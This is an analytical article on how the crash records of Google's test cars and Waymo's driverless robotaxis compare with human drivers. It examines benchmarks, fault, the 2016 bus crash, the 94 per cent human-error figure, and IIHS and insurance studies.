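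All three groups relied on Google for the mileage and most of their information about the crashes. Google's cars drove themselves for only about 57 per cent of their total distance, and Schoettle and Sivak note that the company did not disclose why its employees drove the rest. If they tended to take the wheel on harder roads, the autonomous miles were easier than the ones people drive.

Three of the 11 crashes date from before California's reporting rule, when Google alone decided what to publish. The cars drove roughly 850,000 autonomous miles in that time, a rate of about 3.5 crashes per million miles. Dixit, Chand and Nair calculated a rate of 21.2 per million miles for September 2014 to November 2015, when the rule was in force. A sixfold increase is very unlikely to be chance. The team's move from freeways to city streets explains at least part of it, but Google may also have recorded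 minor contacts less completely before the rule required it to report them.

The choice of period most affects the one firm result in Google's favour. Over all years combined, Google's cars had less than half as many crashes per mile as the volunteers in the naturalistic study. While the reporting rule applied, the cars had 21.2 crashes per million miles, practically the same as the volunteers' 20.2. Adding the 13 simulated contacts from that period raises the cars' rate to about 52. Even if the simulator was wrong about some of them, the software alone would probably have had more minor crashes per mile than the volunteers.

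### From five times worse to almost three times better

The table shows the main comparisons from the three studies. Rates are per million miles, with 95 per cent confidence intervals for the self-driving cars in brackets. A ratio below 1 means the self-driving cars had the lower rate.

| Study | Crashes counted | Autonomous miles | Rate for the cars | Human benchmark | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
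| Schoettle and Sivak, before adjustment | 11, of any severity | 1,214,626 | 9.1 (4.5–16.3) | 1.9, police-recorded, nationwide | 4.8 |
| Schoettle and Sivak, after adjustment | 11, of any severity | 1,214,626 | 9.1 (4.5–16.3) | 4.1, with estimated unreported crashes | 2.2 |
| Blanco and colleagues, national estimate | 4, police-reportable | 1,266,611 | 3.2 (0.9–8.1) | 4.2, with estimated unreported crashes | 0.75 |
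| Blanco and colleagues, volunteers | 4, police-reportable | 1,266,611 | 3.2 (0.9–8.1) | 5.8, police-reportable | 0.54 |
| Blanco and colleagues, volunteers | 11, of any severity | 1,266,611 | 8.7 (4.3–15.5) | 20.2, of any severity | 0.43 |
| Teoh and Kidd | 3, police-reportable | about 1,370,000 | 2.19 (0.44–6.39) | 6.06, police-recorded, Mountain View | 0.36 |

The first ratio is about 13 times the last, although the mileage hardly differs. Counting three crashes instead of 11, over a slightly longer distance, lowers the cars' crash rate by a factor of 4.1. Replacing the national benchmark with Mountain View's raises the human crash rate by a factor of 3.2. Multiplied together, these two changes account for the whole difference, so it can be explained without the cars having driven any better.

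The Mountain View benchmark is higher partly because city streets have more crashes per mile than the national mix of roads. It may also count every driver involved rather than every crash, as the 2026 study by Teoh and colleagues does.

The ratio of 4.8 is the least informative of the six, because it compares every contact involving Google's cars with only the human crashes that police recorded. The last four rows compare more similar crashes, and Google's cars do better in all four. But the three rows for police-reportable crashes are each based on only three or four crashes, and in all three the human benchmark falls within the interval for Google's cars.

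## Who caused the crash, and why that is a separate question

Google did not hold the frequent hits from behind against its software, because its strongest claim was about blame. In May 2015 Urmson wrote that the self-driving car had never been the cause of an accident. The Associated Press noted in the Los Angeles Times' *Google acknowledges 11 accidents with its self-driving cars* (2015) that "cause" is a key word here. A crash rate cannot confirm or refute Urmson's claim, because it counts a car waiting at a red light the same as the car that hits it.

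Four relations between a car and a crash are easy to confuse:

- A car is involved in a crash if it is one of the vehicles that collide. When a passing car's mirror brushed the sensor of a waiting Lexus in April 2015, the Lexus was involved, though it had done nothing.
- A driver is legally at fault if the crash results from breaking a traffic rule or driving carelessly. The driver who rolled through a stop sign and hit a Lexus on El Camino Real in February 2015 broke such a rule.
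- A car contributes to a crash if its behaviour helps to bring it about, lawfully or not. When the test car KITT braked suddenly at a traffic light and a pickup ran into it, as Duhigg describes, the pickup's driver may have been following too closely, but the braking contributed.
- A driver is able to avoid a crash if a different reaction would prevent it, whoever is to blame. Google's cars paused before entering a junction when the light turned green. The technology site TNW describes a case in which the car waited for a cyclist who had just missed another vehicle. Had they collided, the cyclist might have been at fault, but the car could prevent it.

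A record of never being at fault is only partial evidence of good driving, because good drivers also avoid many crashes that would have been someone else's fault.

### The case for blaming the driver behind

Weiss (2015), in *Google's Self-Driving Cars Crash 'Surprisingly Often'*, counted 14 accidents by July 2015. In 11 of them, another vehicle had run into the back of Google's car. The latest accident happened on 1 July in Mountain View, where a Lexus was driving itself towards a green light. Traffic had backed up on the far side, so the Lexus and two other cars stopped to keep the junction clear. Another car then hit the Lexus at 17 miles per hour without braking, according to Urmson's account in Infosecurity Magazine's *Google's Self-Driving Cars Collide 'Surprisingly Often'*. TechRadar's *Dear humans, please stop crashing into Google's self-driving cars* reports that three Google employees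 went to hospital with minor whiplash.

The case against the other driver is strong here. Drivers have to leave enough room to stop, and someone in a stationary car can do little about a vehicle coming from behind. The Lexus also stopped for a good reason, and two other drivers stopped too.

Google attributed such crashes to inattention. Waymo's *Distracted Driving* (2015), written when the project was still part of Google, says that about 660,000 American drivers are using a phone or other device at any moment during daylight. Distraction helps explain why people run into stationary cars, but not why they would hit Google's cars more often than others, since distracted drivers also follow other cars.

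Consumer Watchdog suggested in June 2015 that the cars might stop more quickly than human drivers expect. Google replied that most of its cars had been stationary when the other vehicle hit them, according to Insurance Journal's *Google to Issue Monthly Reports on Self-Driving Car Accidents* (2015). That is a good answer to the charge of sudden braking, but a car can also stop, or stay stopped, where other drivers don't expect it to. For example, the pause at green lights protects the car from late traffic on the cross street, but a driver behind may see the light change, assume the car will go and drive into it.

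Later crash reports support the idea that the car in front is sometimes responsible. In a 2026 study, Teoh and colleagues read descriptions of crashes involving several companies' self-driving vehicles. Among front-to-rear crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police, the self-driving vehicle struck the other vehicle in about 6 per cent but was likely the primary contributor in 13 per cent. So in at least some of these crashes, the researchers judged the self-driving vehicle likely to be mainly responsible even though the other vehicle ran into it.

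### How to test the objection

People often cite the share of crashes in which another vehicle hit the self-driving car from behind. Goodall found that this share was 73 per cent for crashes in autonomous mode in California. Rear-end collisions make up about a third of all American crashes. But a high share can be a sign of good driving. Suppose human drivers have 20 crashes per million miles, and in four of them another vehicle hits them from behind. If a self-driving car prevents 15 of the other 16 crashes but is still hit from behind four times over the same distance, it will have five crashes, and its share will be 80 per cent instead of 20.

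The test is therefore to compare how often per mile other vehicles rear-end each group of cars on similar roads. Goodall did this with 256 Californian crash reports from October 2014 to March 2020 and age-weighted data from the volunteers in the naturalistic driving study. If a safety driver took over just before the impact, Goodall counted the crash as autonomous. The table gives the rates with 95 per cent confidence intervals. Cruise was General Motors' self-driving company, and Waymo's figures include Google's project.

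| Vehicles | Where they mostly drove | Struck from behind, per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving test cars, all companies | California | 17.2 (14.2–20.7) |
| Cruise | Downtown San Francisco | 43.6 (33.5–56.0) |
| Waymo | Suburban Mountain View | 10.4 (7.5–14.0) |
| Volunteers | All roads | 3.6 (3.0–4.3) |
| Volunteers | Business and industrial areas | 7.6 (6.1–9.4) |
| Volunteers | Dense urban areas | 6.6 (2.0–16.0) |

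Other drivers hit Waymo's cars almost three times as often as they hit the volunteers' cars overall. Compared with volunteers driving in business and industrial areas, the setting most like Mountain View's main roads, the rate was only about 1.4 times as high, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of Waymo's apparent disadvantage therefore comes from where its cars drove. The comparison is less clear for Cruise, because the study's urban driving may have taken place in areas much less dense than downtown San Francisco.

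Goodall then separated the crashes by whether the car that was hit was moving or stopped. In business and industrial areas, other vehicles hit the volunteers' cars 6.5 times per million miles while they were moving and 1.8 times while they were stationary. For the self-driving cars of all companies, the rates were 8.4 while moving and 8.9 while stationary. Only the difference for stationary cars was significant. Goodall concluded that if the self-driving cars' behaviour contributes to these crashes, the likely reason is when and where they stop, rather than how hard they brake.

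The pattern is stronger for Waymo alone. Its cars were stationary in 37 of 47 such crashes, or 79 per cent. Splitting its overall rate in that proportion gives about 8.2 hits per million miles while stationary and 2.2 while moving. Compared with volunteers in business and industrial areas, Waymo's cars were hit over four times as often when stationary, but only a third as often when moving. So Google was right that its cars were mostly stationary when hit, and the figures don't support the charge that they braked suddenly. The figures also don't show whether a human driver would have stopped in the same places.

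Some of the difference may arise because these are rates per mile, and a car that waits at more red lights per mile gives other drivers more chances to hit it while it stands. Companies and the study's analysts may also have differed on when a slowing car counted as stopped. A better test would compare hits per stop at the same kinds of junction. Many self-driving cars were turning right when another vehicle hit them, and journalists had noticed that they came to a full stop before turning right on red. But the naturalistic study has no figures on how often human drivers get hit while turning right. Whatever caused the difference, it did not last for Waymo, whose driverless cars have not had a higher rate than human drivers.

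### The sandbags on El Camino Real

On the afternoon of 14 February 2016, a Lexus was driving itself east along El Camino Real in Mountain View and signalled a right turn at Castro Street. Its lane was wide enough for two lines of cars. The Lexus moved to the right side of the lane to pass the cars waiting at the red light, according to the state crash report quoted in The Robot Report.

Google had programmed its cars to keep close to the kerb when waiting to turn right from a wide lane only several weeks before the crash. Waymo's *Scenes from the streets* (2016), Google's own account of the crash, explains that human drivers do this because a car waiting in the middle of the lane holds up everyone behind it. Google wanted its cars to follow "the spirit of the road" as well as the law.

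Sandbags around a storm drain blocked the way, so the Lexus stopped. According to the report quoted in Dezeen's *Google's self-driving vehicle crashes with bus in California* (2016), the other cars in the lane drove past it when the light turned green, while a bus approached from behind. The Lexus let a few cars pass and then began to move back towards the centre of the lane. Its left front hit the right side of the bus. The Lexus was travelling at 2 miles per hour and the bus at 15.

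The software had detected the bus but predicted that it would give way, because the Lexus was ahead of it. The safety driver was watching the bus in the mirror and also expected it to slow down or stop. Google supposed the bus driver expected the Lexus to stay where it was.

About three seconds passed between the safety driver's judgement and the impact, according to Consumer Watchdog's summary of the report. In that time, a bus at 15 miles per hour travels 66 feet, and a car at 2 miles per hour travels less than 9. At that speed the Lexus could have stopped almost at once, so the safety driver had time to prevent the crash. The driver saw no reason to, because the car's prediction seemed right, and safety drivers are a weak check on predictions they agree with.

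Google wrote that "we clearly bear some responsibility", because there would have been no collision if its car hadn't moved. On its own, that test is too broad, because it covers everything that contributed to a crash. There would also have been no collision if the bus had stopped, and a car hit from behind would usually have avoided the crash if it had kept going. Google had not applied the test to the rear-end crashes. A better reason for holding the Lexus responsible is that it moved into the path of a vehicle already travelling along the lane.

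An independent claims adjuster had not yet decided who was liable, though the local transport authority said its driver was not to blame, according to Vision Systems Design's *Google self-driving car collides with bus in minor accident*. The crash crumpled the front left of the Lexus, flattened a tyre and tore off a radar. CBS News' *DMV* reports that nobody was hurt.

Google replayed the crash and thousands of variations in its simulator and changed the software so that the cars would expect buses and other large vehicles to yield less often than smaller ones. The change addresses this particular mistake, but Google could learn only from more driving whether it made the cars better at negotiating with other drivers in general.

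### What one crash did to the record

A month before the bus crash, Fortune wrote that Google's cars had been in 17 accidents, that Google was never at fault, and that the cars had not hit any other cars. On the last point, Fortune overlooked the August 2011 crash, when an employee was driving. USA Today's *Google car hits bus, first time at fault* (2016) treated the bus crash as the end of that clean record, and Crowe (2016), in *Google Self-Driving Car Caused its First Accident*, went further than Google's admission of "some" responsibility.

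The statistical damage depends on how many crashes an average driver would have caused. If each crash has one driver at fault, drivers cause crashes at the national crash rate, which is 1.9 per million miles in police records and about 4.1 with an estimate for unreported crashes. The cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode, over which average drivers would cause 2.5 or 5.3 crashes. Under the Poisson distribution, the chances of matching Google's record by luck are:

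| At-fault crashes expected from average drivers | Chance of none | Chance of one at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5, from police records | 8 per cent | 29 per cent |
| 5.3, with unreported crashes | 0.5 per cent | 3 per cent |

Even after the bus crash, Google's record was still fairly good evidence that its cars caused fewer crashes than average drivers, if we use the higher estimate of how often people cause crashes. Under the lower estimate, the record had never been conclusive, and the bus crash made it weak evidence. The higher estimate is the fairer comparison because it includes small crashes, which Google also had to report, though the assumption that each crash has one culprit is rough.

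The comparison also has two problems that more miles would not solve. Google itself judged who was to blame in most of these crashes. The record also leaves out ten contacts that safety drivers prevented but that, according to simulations, would otherwise have happened and been the fault of Google's car.

### Where the 94 per cent comes from

Google also used blame to argue for self-driving cars in general. In his May 2015 post, Urmson wrote that driver error causes 94 per cent of crashes, according to ITS International's *Self driving car safety perspectives*. That figure seems to imply that replacing human drivers would prevent nearly all crashes.

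Smith (2013), in *Human error as a cause of vehicle crashes*, traces similar figures back to a 1979 American study, which found human error to be a definite or probable cause of 90 to 93 per cent of crashes. A 1980 British study put the figure at 95 per cent. According to Visual Expert, David Shinar, who worked on the American study, later said that people often cite it for the wrong reason. It had identified behaviour that, if different, would have prevented the crash. Google accepted some responsibility for the bus crash by the same broad test, which identifies behaviour that contributed to a crash but does not establish who was to blame.

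The 94 per cent figure comes from a survey by the federal road safety agency NHTSA. Between July 2005 and December 2007, its researchers went to crash scenes before the police had cleared them, interviewed drivers and witnesses, and inspected the vehicles and the road. NHTSA's *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2008) describes how they broke each crash into a chain of events. The critical event was the one that made the collision unavoidable, such as a car drifting off the road. The critical reason was the immediate reason for that event, often the last failure in the chain. The researchers listed everything else that might have played a part as associated factors.

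NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2015) covers 5,470 crashes, weighted to represent about 2.2 million. Researchers normally assigned one critical reason to each crash. They attributed it to a driver in 94 per cent of crashes, to a vehicle in 2 per cent and to the road or weather in another 2 per cent, and it was unknown in the rest. NHTSA warns readers not to interpret the critical reason as the cause of the crash or as a finding of fault.

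In one of the survey's cases, a woman driving a pickup in heavy rain accelerated to pass a minivan, lost control and hit a concrete wall and then the minivan. Her rear tyres had only 1/32 of an inch of tread left. NHTSA presents the case as an example of a vehicle deficiency, yet the critical reason recorded was the driver's decision to go too fast for the conditions. The tyres and the wet road appear only as associated factors. In another case, a driver went through a stop sign that was completely covered by leaves, and the researchers assigned the critical reason to the road rather than the driver.

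Each crash gets a single reason, so better tyres or roads might also prevent some of the 94 per cent. New tyres, for example, might have prevented the pickup crash just as well as a slower driver. NHTSA's researchers also inspected vehicles mostly from the outside, so they could miss internal defects. Smith reports that several NHTSA officials deliberately avoided speaking of causes when they used the figure. Streetsblog's *The 94% Solution* (2020) criticises the US transportation secretary and others for misusing it.

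### Why automation would not prevent 94 per cent of crashes

Software that replaces the driver removes the driver's errors but can make its own. Smith describes this as a shift of some error from the driver to the designer. In the bus crash, the Lexus's software made a "false assumption of others' actions", which is on NHTSA's list of driver errors. If an employee had been driving, the same crash would have counted as human error.

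The figure also doesn't measure how often people crash. The survey covered only crashes, so drivers could account for 94 per cent of them whether people crashed every thousand miles or every million. To predict what automation would prevent, researchers need to know how often the software would fail in situations that people now handle well. The survey left out the sort of crash that Google's cars mostly had, because it included only crashes to which an ambulance had been sent and in which at least one car needed towing.

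IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (June 2020) used the same survey to estimate how many crashes automation might prevent. The researchers sorted drivers' mistakes in more than 5,000 crashes into five groups: perceiving, predicting, deciding, controlling the car, and being incapacitated, for example by drink or sleep. They assumed that every vehicle drove itself, saw perfectly and never broke down, but otherwise took the same risks as people. They estimated that such vehicles would prevent the 23 per cent of crashes that resulted only from errors of perception and the 10 per cent that involved an incapacitated driver, but that about two-thirds of crashes could still happen.

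Partners for Automated Vehicle Education (PAVE), a group of self-driving technology companies, objected the same day. PAVE (2020) argued that companies can program their cars never to speed or break traffic laws, violations the study blamed for another 38 per cent of crashes. Adding that share to the institute's unrounded 34 per cent gives 72 per cent. Insurance Journal's *Autonomous Car Makers Dispute Insurance Study’s Low Estimate of Crashes* (2020) reports that the group also called determining such rates "fundamentally speculative", a criticism that applies to its own figure too.

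The two sides drew on the same crashes but disagreed about how companies would design their cars. The institute said that self-driving cars would have to put safety ahead of passengers' wish to arrive quickly, and the industry replied that they would. On speeding, the industry has the better argument, because a company can set a limit in software and has good reason to keep to it. It is harder to program a car never to misjudge other people. Even a car that obeys the law has to predict whether a bus will let it in, and Google's car, moving at 2 miles per hour, wrongly predicted that one would.

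Both estimates also assume sensors and software that never fail. In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. IIHS notes that the vehicle's system at first struggled to identify her, then did not predict that she would cross in front of it, and finally failed to steer or brake correctly. Even the institute's one-third estimate therefore applies only if the technology works perfectly and there are no human drivers.

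## What changed when the driver was removed

Google's record up to 2016 measured the software and the safety driver together, and a handful of crashes decided whether it looked better or worse than that of human drivers. In a driverless car, no one can grab the wheel before a collision, so the record reflects the software without a safety driver's help, and nobody has to decide which mode the car was in at impact. The comparison also depends less on a few crashes now that the cars have driven much farther. Google had about 1.3 million autonomous miles when its car hit the bus, and Waymo had 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026.

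The comparison still has other faults. Waymo supplies the mileage and chooses where its cars drive. It also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its vehicle, even those it had to report because someone alleged that the vehicle contributed. It does so because police databases also omit vehicles that had no contact. That keeps the comparison even, but a crash like the one in 2011, when the Camry spun across a freeway beside Google's Prius, would not be counted.

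### Outcomes that go missing less often

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report a crash if the automation was running at any time in the 30 seconds before it. A takeover one second before impact, as on El Camino Real in 2015, therefore no longer keeps a crash out of the federal data on automated driving.

At first the order covered any physical contact, so many of the reported collisions were trivial. In 41 per cent of those Waymo reported, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mile per hour. On 16 June 2025 an amendment introduced damage thresholds closer to those for reporting human drivers' crashes, as Teoh and colleagues explain. A fall in reported crashes after that date may therefore be due to the new rule rather than better driving.

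The human records have the opposite weakness, because many crashes are missing from them. Waymo reduces the problem by concentrating on more serious outcomes, which people are more likely to report than minor damage:

- **Any injury:** a crash in which anyone, inside or outside the car, reportedly gets hurt.
- **Airbag deployment:** a crash in which an airbag goes off in any of the vehicles.
- **Serious injury or worse:** a crash in which, according to the police report, someone dies or suffers an incapacitating injury.

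Only the first benchmark includes a correction for unreported crashes. Waymo uses a federal estimate that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported, so it divides the recorded human rate by 0.68. Without this correction, Waymo's current 82 per cent advantage in injury crashes would still be 74 per cent.

The human benchmark has also become more local. Waymo counts crashed passenger vehicles on ordinary streets in the counties where its cars operate, and leaves out freeways. It then weights each part of a county by how much its own cars drive there:

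**benchmark = sum over all areas of (share of Waymo's miles in the area × human crash rate in the area)**

Suppose people crash 6 times per million miles downtown and twice per million in the suburbs. If they do a tenth of their driving downtown, the city's average is 2.4. A robotaxi fleet that does half its driving downtown should be compared with a human rate of 4.

This weighting cannot adjust for the time of day, because the human mileage data are yearly averages. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, so if Waymo drives more at those hours than people do, the human benchmark is too low and the comparison understates Waymo's advantage.

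### From 7 million miles to 271 million

Waymo's researchers published their main results in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. The first paper, by Kusano and colleagues (2024), covered 7.1 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. techyes (2023) reports that the cars had 85 per cent fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. The reduction in all police-reported crashes was 55 per cent.

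In 2025 the same group extended the analysis to 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash. According to Waymo, injury crashes at junctions were 96 per cent less frequent than for human drivers, crashes that injured pedestrians were 92 per cent less frequent, and crashes that injured cyclists or motorcyclists were 82 per cent less frequent.

Insurance claims provide separate evidence that doesn't rely on police records. Di Lillo and colleagues, working with the reinsurer Swiss Re, compared liability claims, in which someone seeks payment from the insurer of the car they hold responsible. These claims measure blame more closely than crash counts do. Over 3.8 million miles, Waymo's cars had 76 per cent fewer property damage claims than human drivers and no bodily injury claims. Over 25.3 million miles, they had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims.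 Waymo took part in this work, so the research team was not independent.

In September 2026 Waymo announced that its cars had 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers. The table gives the counts behind this and related claims. The counts in the first three rows are calculated from the percentages and the number of crashes avoided, which Waymo publishes.

| Outcome, through June 2026 | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
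|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Injury to a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

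The 95 per cent reduction is based on three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. The IIHS comparison of 2017 also counted three crashes, but human drivers would have had about eight over the same distance. Under the Poisson distribution, three crashes in the newer comparison are consistent with a reduction of 85 to 99 per cent, so luck is not a plausible explanation.

Missing police reports are a greater worry, because Waymo classifies an injury as serious only after it has obtained the report and marks the case as unknown until then. Three additional crashes with serious injuries would lower the reduction from 95 to 90 per cent.

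Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes Than Humans* suggests that the robotaxis are probably even safer than these figures indicate, because people leave so many crashes unreported. That may be true for airbag deployments and serious injuries, where Waymo doesn't correct for underreporting. But the figure for injuries in general already includes that correction, so applying it again would count the unreported crashes twice.

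The percentages also vary between cities, mostly because human drivers' crash rates do. Waymo's own rate of injury crashes ranges only from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The reduction is therefore 90 per cent in San Francisco and 65 per cent in Los Angeles, although Waymo's crash rates in the two cities are similar.

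The airbag figures suggest that pooling all the miles since the start does not hide a recent deterioration. Waymo earlier counted 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million. About 46 more occurred in the next 200 million miles, or 0.23 per million. The rate has roughly halved, though the mix of cities has also changed.

### The Insurance Institute counts again

In July 2026, Teoh and colleagues read crash descriptions and kept only the police-reportable cases, as two of them had done for Google's cars in 2017. This time they also wanted to deal with unreported human crashes without estimating their number.

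The analysis began with the federal reports on driverless-capable vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. Many crashes appeared more than once. For example, General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise both reported Cruise's crashes, and Waymo's contractor for test drivers reported some of the same crashes that Waymo did.

| What remained after each step | Number |
|---|---|
| Reports from all companies | 1,692 |
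| Separate incidents, without duplicates | 977 |
| Crashes on public roads with the automation engaged and a usable description | 736 |
| Definitely (80) or possibly (79) police-reportable | 159 |
| Of these, involving Waymo | 89 |
| Of these, with nobody in the driver's seat | 64 |

The researchers used judgement to narrow the 736 crashes to 159, or 22 per cent. For each crash, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. Without that condition, a broken sensor alone could make a crash count. A crash counted as reportable whenever an airbag went off. If someone complained of pain but then left the scene, it usually did not count. Two of the three researchers had to agree, and all three discussed the remaining cases.

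The human crash rate comes from police-recorded crashes in the urban areas of Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, again excluding freeways. Human drivers there had 4.06 crash involvements per million miles. Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28, which is 68 per cent lower, with a confidence interval from 60 to 75 per cent. At the human rate, there would have been about 203 crashes over Waymo's 50 million miles, compared with the 64 Waymo had.

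How much depends on the reading of the descriptions? Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes in the sample of 736. The result changes greatly with the share that one counts:

| Waymo's driverless crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| Definitely or possibly police-reportable | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Definitely police-reportable | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

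The first row has the same flaw as the earliest studies because it compares all Waymo crashes, however minor, with human crashes recorded by police. It also shows that Waymo's advantage would disappear only if 139 of the 308 crashes that coders excluded as too minor should have been counted.

Teoh and colleagues check their own judgement against police involvement, which the reports mention in 68 per cent of the crashes they coded as reportable, 42 per cent of the possible ones and 16 per cent of the rest. They conclude that their count is, if anything, too high, but the last group is so large that 16 per cent of it amounts to many crashes. Applied to Waymo's driverless crashes, the three shares give about 83 with police involvement instead of 64, and a rate 59 per cent below the human one, which is still a large advantage. The figure of 83 may well be too high, because police do not always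 file a report and may take an interest in a robotaxi's scrape that they would ignore between two ordinary cars.

The injury figures are a further reason for confidence. Teoh and colleagues found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's 82 per cent, using a different method to allow for missing reports. Waymo counts its own minor injury crashes and raises the human rate, while Teoh and colleagues exclude the minor ones and leave the human rate unchanged.

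### Who hit whom, and where

The study also separates rear-end crashes in which Waymo's car hit the vehicle ahead from those in which it was hit from behind, which Waymo's published totals combine. In crashes between two vehicles, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91 per cent less often per mile than human drivers did. Waymo's cars had only two such crashes, but the smallest reduction within the confidence interval is still 63 per cent.

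Waymo's driverless cars were hit from behind 40 per cent less often than human-driven cars, although Google's test cars had looked prone to such crashes. The estimate is uncertain, with an interval from 65 per cent lower to 3 per cent higher. The driverless cars may therefore be hit from behind as often as human-driven cars, but there is no sign in the data that they are hit more often.

Cyclists were the only group for which Waymo's crash rate was higher than human drivers', by 19 per cent. That figure is based on three crashes, so the confidence interval is too wide to support a conclusion. Waymo's later and much larger set of data shows a clear reduction in injuries to cyclists.

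Waymo's 555,000 miles in Austin were too few to show whether the city was another exception. Waymo had two crashes there, where human drivers would have had 1.9. Its crash rate was 3 per cent higher than that of human drivers, or 4 per cent in IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), apparently because IIHS rounded later in the calculation. The true rate could be anything from about 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles. Waymo has since driven 21 million driverless miles in Austin and reports 84 per cent fewer injury crashes than the benchmark.

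Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's crash rate was only 35 per cent lower than the human rate in San Francisco, compared with 76 per cent lower in Phoenix and 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles. The human rate covered the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's cars stayed roughly within San Francisco itself. If the city's dense streets produce more crashes per mile than the surrounding area, the human rate of 2.40 is too low for a fair comparison.

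The injury benchmarks differ even more. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate in San Francisco at about 1.3 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 6.7. Correcting for unreported crashes raises the lower figure only to about 1.9. Most of the remaining gap presumably comes from Waymo's narrower area and its weighting towards busy streets. Waymo's approach is better in principle because it compares driving in the same places, but the size of the 90 per cent reduction in San Francisco depends on this choice of benchmark.

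### The warning about federal data

Teoh and colleagues spent much of their effort cleaning the records. Companies had blacked out parts of almost every description, and sometimes all of it, and phrases such as "minor damage" could mean many things. The researchers doubt that anyone can keep doing this work by hand. An analysis by other researchers that ran only six months longer, to June 2025, already had nearly 50 per cent more incidents.

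They want NHTSA to mark one main record for each crash, stop companies from redacting whole descriptions, and state who or what was driving just before impact. Above all, they want companies to report mileage by month and place, separately for driverless and supervised cars. They can now calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company publishes the necessary mileage. IIHS's president, David Harkey, said the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

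The June 2025 amendment helps with one of these problems, since researchers will have fewer trivial contacts to remove, but it does nothing about human drivers who fail to report. It also made matters worse for three months, because NHTSA dropped the postcode from the reporting form and restored it only in September 2025.

### Objections to the comparison

Anyone can download Waymo's mileage and match its crashes to the federal reports, so others can check the arithmetic, but the mileage is still Waymo's own figure. A modest error in it would not matter much, because the difference in the IIHS study would disappear only if Waymo had driven about 16 million driverless miles instead of 50 million.

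The average human driver is a low standard because the benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues accept that having fewer crashes than this group does not make a car "safe". Waymo replies that the average is the right standard for judging how road safety changes when its cars replace the driving that people do now.

Waymo's crash rate cannot be compared with that of sober, attentive drivers. Crash records often note that a driver was drunk, but no one knows how many miles people drive sober. Waymo does compare its software's ability to avoid collisions with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the danger, but that does not produce a crash rate. Sober drivers would need an injury crash rate less than a fifth of the average to erase Waymo's advantage. That seems unlikely, since other drivers' mistakes also put sober people into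 crashes.

The age of the cars made little difference to the comparison. Waymo's fleet is modern, and new cars have features such as automatic emergency braking, so the Swiss Re study also compared Waymo with human drivers in cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo had 86 per cent fewer property damage claims than this group, compared with 88 per cent fewer than human drivers overall. For bodily injury claims, the reduction was 90 per cent, compared with 92 per cent overall.

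**There are too few deaths for a reliable comparison with human drivers.** Waymo agrees and does not report deaths separately. No one died in a Waymo crash in the IIHS study, but average human drivers would be expected to have only 1.1 fatal crashes over the same distance, with a one-in-three chance of having none. Over 271 million miles, they would be expected to have about six. If Waymo's count of three crashes with a serious injury or death is complete, at most three were fatal. Average drivers would have three or fewer fatal crashes over that distance about 15 per cent of the time.

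Waymo's researchers also simulated fatal crashes that had happened in Chandler, Arizona, replacing each driver in turn with their software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. These results support the expectation of fewer deaths, but they have the same weakness as Google's replays, because Waymo built both the simulator and the software.

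Waymo's driverless cars can still request information from a remote employee in confusing situations. A safety driver's help distorted Google's record because the company was testing cars that would eventually have to drive without it. Remote help is a permanent part of Waymo's service, so a crash rate that includes it measures the safety of the service for passengers and other road users, but not how safely the software would drive alone. The federal data cannot separate the software's performance from the effect of remote help, and they do not distinguish an employee who gives advice from one who steers.

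Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars have easy roads, because they travel only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Waymo and IIHS both partly address this by leaving freeways out of the human data and using the same cities, but the match is still imperfect. In the IIHS study, 48 per cent of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with a limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes, though the limit is unknown for almost a quarter of the human drivers' crashes.

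Slow streets probably make Waymo's crashes milder. Among all the companies' crashes in the study, 18 per cent of those on streets with the lowest speed limits were police-reportable, compared with 44 per cent of those on roads with limits above 45. Some of the 68 per cent reduction may therefore come from the streets. The comparison includes no driving in snow, by Waymo or by humans, because it hardly ever snows in the cities studied. The results cover only those cities, and Waymo now operates in 15 metropolitan areas.

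Many of the cars are empty, so they have no occupants to injure. Of Waymo's 64 police-reportable crashes, 31 involved a car with nobody inside. Of these, 19 per cent had an injury or an unknown outcome, compared with 45 per cent of those with passengers. If the empty cars' crashes had led to injuries as often as the others, Waymo's rate would still be about two-thirds below the human one. Waymo considers airbag deployments a better test because airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and the reduction in deployments is just as large.

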